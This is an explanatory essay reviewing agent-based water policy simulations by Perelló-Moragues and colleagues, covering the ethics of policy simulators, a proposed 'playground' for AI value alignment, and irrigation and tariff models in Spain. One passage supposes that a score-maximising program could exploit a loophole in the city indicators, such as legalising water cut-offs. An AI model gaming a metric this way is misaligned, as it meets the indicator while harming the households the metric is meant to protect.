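An earlier, simpler version shows how an average can mislead. Perelló-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling policy shift advocacy*, simulated a gentrifying district with 200 households and two influencers. Every month the poorest households had to leave, and wealthier ones with environmental values replaced them. Water use fell, and bills no longer covered the cost of the service. One influencer then demanded an end to social aid, and 10% to 20% of households supported this demand for about two years. Support faded as the newcomers arrived, and average satisfaction recovered. However, the average covers only current residents. Almost all the original residents had left within eight to ten years, and the model doesn't record what happened to them.

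### Ethical concerns about policy simulators

Researchers who build such models have warned about their use in government. Perelló-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues discuss this warning in *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making*, citing Aodha and Edmonds on the pitfalls. A model can contain errors that nobody notices. It can become a black box whose users don't know its assumptions, or make people so used to one view of a problem that they don't look for another. In the worst case, officials hand over their responsibility to it.

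Perelló-Moragues and colleagues divide the ethical questions into three levels:

- **The policy model.** The modeller decides what exists in the simulated world and which indicators stand for which values. Users cannot assess a policy by a value that the model leaves out.
- **The design of the simulator.** It should be technically reliable, represent the interests of everyone concerned and allow audits. One of their tests is whether the model could withstand a public hearing.
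- **The use of the simulator.** An official may use it to explore options, to support an argument in a negotiation or to justify a decision. The official remains responsible in each case, and needs to know the model's limits.

They respond to the warning by making the values explicit at every level, so that people can see and dispute them. This deals well with hidden value judgements. For example, the switch in the social-justice indicator is easy to find because the thesis prints the rule. But explicit values don't make a model's account of human behaviour correct. If real households do not choose their politics by matching lists of values, the simulated city will mislead its users even if its assumptions are explicit. The thesis recognises this risk, says that a simulator does not validate itself, and calls for fieldwork and for experts who can interpret the results.

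### The playground proposal

In the 2019 *Playground* paper, Perelló-Moragues and Noriega grant that public fears of AI may be justified, but ask readers to look past "the Frankenstein/Terminator image" to dangers specific to AI. They describe three strategies. The first relies on ethical education and a sense of responsibility among the people who build AI. The second uses laws, standards and certification. The third uses AI to solve the problems AI causes, either by teaching machines to do the right thing or by building systems that are provably aligned with a set of values.

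Perelló-Moragues and Noriega doubt that anyone will solve the value-alignment problem for every autonomous system. They would rather start with a restricted class of systems, where researchers can state questions precisely and compare answers. Chess once gave AI researchers a shared problem of this kind, and RoboCup, a football competition for robots, did the same for robotics. Perelló-Moragues and Noriega propose simulated policy-making as a similar "playground" for alignment.

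They chose policy-making because it separates building values into the rules of a system from building them into the agents that act under those rules. In the city model, values are built into the rules through the tariffs and the cap, and into the agents through the household profiles. The thesis applies the same division to self-driving cars. A designer can make each car cautious or selfish, while a road authority judges the whole traffic system by its safety or its environmental impact.

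The shared problem would be an ideal city with a published set of indicators and rules for value aggregation. Perelló-Moragues and Noriega wanted a public platform with a working simulator, data, tools and "game rules" for standard experiments. Researchers could use it to test policies and designs for artificial agents.

The comparison with chess is weak in one respect, because winning is the actual goal of chess, whereas a high score in the simulated city only stands for the values people care about. A program that searched for the best score in the existing city model might well find that legalising cut-offs pleases the advocates of social justice. Publishing the indicators would help others notice such a loophole, but it wouldn't stop the program from exploiting it.

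Simulated households also differ from modern AI systems because the programmer writes their values and can read them at any time. Developers cannot be sure what a trained AI system has learned to pursue, which is a large part of the alignment problem. The platform could show how well a set of rules works when agents are selfish. Researchers could also place an AI system in the simulated city and watch what it does, but good behaviour there would not prove that it behaves well elsewhere.

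Perelló-Moragues had not built the platform when he finished his thesis in 2020. The thesis lists using his framework as a test bed for alignment under future work. The same chapter refers to *Practical reasoning using values* (2019), on which he is second author. That paper describes an artificial agent that has a ranking of values and uses a method of argument to choose actions and arrange them into plans that fit the ranking.

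He also proposes a legal procedure for AI systems, modelled on the environmental impact assessments that governments require for engineering projects. A developer would submit its project to a public authority, which would consult other agencies and stakeholders about what to examine. The developer would then publish an assessment of the likely social effects, and people could object or ask for changes. After a further review, the authority could approve the project on conditions, including measures to prevent or compensate for harm. This procedure, which belongs to the strategy of laws and standards, is less ambitious than a proof of alignment, but it could apply to systems that nobody can prove are aligned.

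## What the water simulations found

Perelló-Moragues and his co-authors built three other water models, which use more real data than their model of a simulated city with political parties. They cover farmers in south-eastern Spain, households in Barcelona, and a new tariff in a small town in the Pyrenees. He led the first two studies and co-authored the third. In all three, the data mostly describe the starting conditions, while the modellers chose the rules for how people respond to a change.

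### Farmers who modernise their irrigation

The irrigation model is a case study in Perelló-Moragues's thesis, and he also published it as an article with Noriega and Poch in 2019. It represents Spanish irrigation communities, which are groups of farmers who share a right to water. To modernise, the members first vote on replacing their open channels with a pressurised network, with votes in proportion to the land each member farms. If the vote passes, each farmer can decide whether to install drip pipes or sprinklers.

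Every simulated year, a farmer chooses a crop, sells the harvest, and compares the resulting profit $P$ with the profit $E$ that modern equipment would have brought. If $E$ is at least as large as $P$, the farmer's disposition to modernise is

$$1 - \gamma \frac{P}{E}$$

Here $\gamma$ stands for caution, and the program sets a negative result to zero. The disposition is then the probability that the farmer favours modernisation that year.

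Farmers who live within 4 km of each other also influence one another, although the model assumes that small and large farms do not influence each other. Before the vote, the model averages each farmer's disposition with those of the neighbours, giving bigger farms more weight. After the vote, farmers look at neighbours who have modernised and are making a profit, and expect to earn the average profit per hectare of those neighbours. A separate caution parameter applies to this imitation. It starts at 1.97 and falls each year by 2% of that starting value, because copying becomes less risky as a technology becomes familiar.

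The next table applies these rules to a farmer who expects 25% more profit.

| Decision | Caution | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the collective project | 0.5 | 60% |
| Modernise the farm, by own calculation | 1.085 | 13% |
| Modernise by imitation, first year | 1.97 | 0% |
| Modernise by imitation, after 20 years | 1.18 | 5% |
| Modernise by imitation, after 30 years | 0.79 | 37% |

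Perelló-Moragues tested the vote on Alhama de Murcia, a community with 2,317 members, for the years 1979 to 2010. The community declined to join a regional modernisation plan in 1981 but decided to modernise in 2000. In 300 runs with 440 simulated farmers, support for modernising rose between 1985 and 1990, then rose again to a slightly higher level between 1995 and 2005. In both periods water was cheaper and more plentiful, so farmers could switch to more valuable crops such as grapes.

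The real decision falls within the second period, but two historical decisions provide little data for testing a model. He set the caution parameter at 0.5 to fit the observations, and the result depends heavily on that value. At 0.5, a farmer who expects to break even has a 50% chance of voting yes, so a majority is likely once nearly everyone expects a small gain. At 0.8, a farmer would need to expect 60% more profit to have the same chance. Because he lacked local data, he based these farmers' wells and attitudes to risk on those of farmers in Campo de Cartagena, with an adjustment for farm size. About 67% of farms in Alhama are smaller than one hectare, compared with 4% in the Cartagena sample.

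The individual stage has better data. An earlier survey had recorded the age, land, water sources and attitudes of 360 of the 3,237 farmers in Campo de Cartagena, along with the spread of the technology from 1975 to 2005. The simulated adoption curve follows the real one closely, but Perelló-Moragues chose the caution parameters by trying different values against that same curve, so this tuning partly explains the close fit. The pauses in adoption are stronger evidence. In both the real data and the simulation, adoption almost stopped in 1981–1984 and 1987–1994, when the community received little water. Three fixed parameters could not easily have produced those pauses without a realistic link between water and profit.

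Small changes in caution greatly affect the outcome. When he lowered one caution parameter from 1.085 to 0.85, many farmers adopted at the start instead of near the end. Without social influence, only 70% ever adopted. Imitation has its own caution parameter, fitted at 1.97, and almost disappears when that parameter exceeds 2. The parameter is designed to decline over time, which also helps produce the late surge, since after about 25 years a farmer may copy neighbours who earn no more than he does.

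The most useful result for a government is that modernising farms saved almost no water. Perelló-Moragues found that simulated communities used almost the same amount whether they modernised gradually, from the start or never. Modern equipment raised the income earned per cubic metre, because farmers used the water they saved to grow more valuable crops that needed more water. A subsidy could therefore achieve full adoption without leaving more water in the river. He suggests that a government wanting to save water would also have to change allocations or tariffs.

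Values play a very small part in this model. In the thesis, Perelló-Moragues calls it a "simple case", in which the policy-maker wants modernity, measured by the adoption rate, and the farmers want only wealth. An economist could have written the same model without mentioning values. The model also cannot represent the farmers described at the start of the thesis, who refused a subsidy in the name of tradition or self-management. Perelló-Moragues argues that the profit motive is plausible in this dry, market-oriented region, but says other communities would need a richer model.

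### Households in Barcelona

The Barcelona model gives households more varied motives. Each household has one of four value profiles, which determine when it looks for a way to save water and what it considers. Perelló-Moragues and colleagues simulated 300 households over 15 years in monthly steps, running each scenario 30 times. They took household sizes, incomes and tariffs from official sources.

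| Profile | Aim | Looks for a change when | Considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Save money | The saving would exceed 3% of the bill | Mostly devices |
| Techno-solutionist | Save money | The saving would exceed 4% of the bill | Only devices |
| Committed | Save water | Use exceeds 140 litres per person per day | Devices and habits equally |
| Environmentalist | Save water | Use exceeds 120 litres per person per day | Only habits |

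The researchers assumed that each profile makes up 25% of the initial population, with no survey of Barcelona residents to support either the shares or the thresholds. Some of the rules are also hard to defend. A tap aerator costs €3 in the model and halves the flow, yet the households that care most about the environment never choose to buy one.

A household that starts looking picks one use of water at random, such as showering, and considers a single alternative. The better the alternative serves the household's aim, the more likely the household is to adopt it, though price also matters if the alternative is a device. Environmentalists never drop a good habit, but other households can when their bill or water use is low enough. Each household also has about four contacts and may copy their habits without evaluating the habits first. The monthly chance of copying is 10% for a contact with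 the same profile and type of housing, 5% if they share only one of these, and zero if they share neither.

The baseline scenario keeps prices and the mix of new households as they are. In the second scenario, water charges triple, and all newcomers are environmentalists who live alone or in pairs in flats with efficient appliances. In the third, charges halve, and new households have five or six members and any of the profiles. The last column of the table shows total demand divided by the number of people, using 30-day months.

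| Scenario | Reported average use (litres per person per day) | People | Total demand (m³ per month) | Total demand per person (litres per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 128 | 1,090 | 3,860 | 118 |
| Small households, high charges | 110 | 965 | 3,080 | 106 |
| Large households, low charges | 116 | 1,450 | 4,590 | 106 |

The two averages differ because the reported one gives every household equal weight, so a person living alone counts as much as a family of six. When every person counts equally, the second and third scenarios tie. Large families with cheap water and mostly ordinary appliances used as little water per person as households in the scenario with tripled charges, efficient appliances and environmentalist newcomers. A person living alone who runs two 100-litre washes a week uses about 29 litres a day on laundry, while a family of four running the same two washes uses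 about 7 litres a day per person.

The second scenario can't isolate the effect of values, because its newcomers differ from the baseline in appliances, housing and household size as well as in profile, and everyone pays more. To do that, the researchers would have to change only the profiles and run the model again. They acknowledge that the model needs a more systematic analysis of this kind.

When the researchers removed social influence from the baseline, average use ended near 140 litres instead of 128. Households satisfied with their bills had no reason to look for savings themselves, but when social influence was present they picked up good habits from others. This result depends on the assumed 10% chance of imitation, and the researchers tested no other values. They also note that neighbours mostly can't see indoor water use, which is a reason to doubt that people copy it so readily.

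Perelló-Moragues and colleagues see "a form of the so-called Jevons Paradox" in the second scenario, but the term does not fit. In the Jevons paradox, efficiency makes a resource cheaper to use, and people respond by using so much more that total consumption rises. In this scenario, water became three times as expensive, and total demand was the lowest of the three scenarios. The city lost part of its water savings because households became smaller and more numerous, and separate households cannot share a wash or a cleaning bucket.

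The model contains a mechanism for the real paradox, since an efficient shower head can lower a household's bill enough that it goes back to long showers. But the mechanism doesn't apply to environmentalists, and all the newcomers in this scenario are environmentalists. The third scenario, with cheap water and mixed profiles, would be a better place to look for the effect.

Two details in the paper would make the study hard to reproduce. The paper gives the average household in the second scenario 2.54 members, slightly more than in the baseline, although every newcomer lives alone or in a pair. The population and growth rate imply about 2.24. The paper also says that every household starts out taking short showers, but its results describe a widespread switch to them. With an ordinary shower head, long showers use about 31 litres more per person per day than short ones, which is more than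 the gap between any two scenarios.

The findings on bills are less sensitive to these problems. Most households spent under 3% of their income on water, but in every scenario some spent 5% to 10%. These were often people living in flats on €3,000 to €9,000 a year. They already used little water, so higher charges would hurt them without conserving much.

### A time-of-use tariff in La Seu d'Urgell

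Vidal Lamolla, Popartan and colleagues (2022) used the third model to examine who gains and loses from a time-of-use tariff. They simulated a year in La Seu d'Urgell, a town of 12,000 people, in 15-minute steps. The town charges more per cubic metre as a household uses more. Under the simulated tariff, the price depends instead on the time of day, at €0.220 off-peak, €0.284 in the middle range and €0.423 at peak hours. The researchers chose these prices to keep the water company's revenue unchanged, and left a separate regional tax as it was.

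The researchers adjusted the simulated households' habits until average use reached 166.2 litres per person per day, compared with 167.8 estimated from the town's records. This match is less impressive than it looks because the estimate assumes that 70% of the water the company measured entering its network reached customers. If the true share were 80%, the target would be about 192 litres. The published habits also don't add up to 166 litres. Showers, toilets and washbasins alone come to about 218 litres per person, so at least one published figure is probably wrong.

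More importantly, the calibration covers how much water people used under the old tariff but does not test how they would respond to a new one. The company also could not provide hourly data, so the researchers used a daily pattern from Barcelona, which is a serious gap when the tariff depends on the time of day.

With the new tariff, total use fell by 17.2%. The next table shows the average changes per person in a year.

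| Income | Water before | Water after | Cut in use | Bill before | Bill after | Cut in bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58.94 m³ | 44.19 m³ | 25.0% | €90.74 | €82.27 | 9.3% |
| Middle | 63.68 m³ | 50.04 m³ | 21.4% | €97.09 | €86.98 | 10.4% |
| High | 93.15 m³ | 83.75 m³ | 10.4% | €155.22 | €137.20 | 11.9% |

The percentages for high incomes are slightly off, since the amounts in that row give cuts of 10.1% and 11.6%, but correcting them doesn't change the pattern. People on low incomes gave up about 15 m³ and saved €8, while people on high incomes gave up 9 m³ and saved €18.

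Much of this unfairness follows from the tariff itself, however the households are simulated. The figures here cover only the company's charges per cubic metre and assume that a household spreads its use equally over the three price periods. A household that uses 16 m³ in four months pays €4.94 under the new tariff, up from €4.78, while one that uses 100 m³ pays €30.90, down from €44.81. Heavy users save because the new tariff drops the old one's penalty for high use. Vidal Lamolla and colleagues recommend subsidies for the poorest households, but the town could also keep a higher price for heavy users within each period.

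The savings also varied widely between value profiles. Clients cut their use by 31.9%, techno-solutionists by 26.4%, committed households by 9.4% and environmentalists by 0.9%. It would be a mistake to conclude that people who care about money save more water than people who care about nature. The rules largely determine this result:

- Clients and techno-solutionists look for savings whenever their projected bill rises from one week to the next. Committed households and environmentalists ignore the price and act only if they use more than an average share.
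- Only clients and techno-solutionists can move a shower or a wash to a cheaper hour, once they have run out of other ways to save.
- Environmentalists cannot replace devices, and a household that buys an efficient device keeps it for good.

Under these rules, any rise in a money-driven household's weekly bill, perhaps because summer is coming, can prompt a purchase that permanently lowers its water use. The size of the difference between peak and off-peak prices hardly matters. Moving a 72-litre shower to off-peak hours saves about one and a half cents and no water.

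The simulated households also start receiving weekly information about their use and their bill when the new tariff begins. The study reports no run with weekly information and the old prices, so the information may account for much of the 17.2%. That figure also depends on the mix of profiles, which nobody had measured in La Seu. It equals the simple average of the four cuts, as one would expect in a town with equal numbers of each profile. A town split evenly between committed households and environmentalists would save about 5%, and one split evenly between clients and techno-solutionists would save about 29%.

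The study also misreports the scale of its model, describing its 256 households as 10% of the town's total. A footnote puts the total at 5,262, which makes the share about 5%. The smaller share does not bias the averages if the sample has the right composition, but it leaves few households in each combination of income and profile.

### What a policy-maker can take from the results

Perelló-Moragues and colleagues say their simulations are meant to clarify the dynamics of a system, not to forecast, and Vidal Lamolla and colleagues likewise say they aim to understand the effects of certain events. This is a reasonable defence of an exploratory model, but the researchers sometimes claim to predict as well. Perelló-Moragues calls the irrigation model predictive for communities like the two he studied, and the tariff study concludes that the new prices "would reduce domestic water use by 17.2%".

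If the models only clarify dynamics, a policy-maker may draw conditional conclusions from them. A town council can learn that a time-of-use tariff might shift costs towards light users and check this against its own bills, but it can't rely on a simulated saving of 17.2% in its budget or drought plan. The models are also more useful for identifying possible problems than for ruling them out, because they can't show a harm that depends on behaviour their rules leave out.

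Results varied in later simulations. In *Understanding the Residential Water Demand Response to Price Changes*, Vidal Lamolla, Molinos Senante and Poch Espallargas (2024) modelled a residential area in Chile, where a 10% rise in price reduced use by only about 0.25% on average. They consider this consistent with earlier research. In *Assessing urban water demand-side management policies before their implementation*, Vidal Lamolla, Molinos Senante and colleagues simulated 125 scenarios that combined changes in block tariffs with non-price "nudges". Demand fell by 8.1% to 15.6%, and the nudges worked better than the price changes, which the researchers attribute to the priority of environmental concerns. At La Seu, however, the households with environmental motives had saved the least. The studies tested different policies, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but a council that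 read only one of them could misjudge which households to target.

Water companies have taken an interest in this work. Vidal Lamolla was affiliated with Aigües de Barcelona, the city's water company, when he published the Chilean study. His doctoral thesis, *Models basats en agents com a eina*, applies agent-based models to four cases and describes the results as useful to policy-makers and to companies like Aigües de Barcelona. This is a judgement about the models' potential, and does not show that a company has used them to set a tariff or that real customers behaved as the simulated ones did.

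A town with smart meters could test the tariff model directly in a trial. It could ask households why they save water, then send them all weekly information and charge a randomly chosen half the new prices. The difference between the halves would show the effect of the prices alone, and the answers would show whether people with different motives respond as the four profiles assume.
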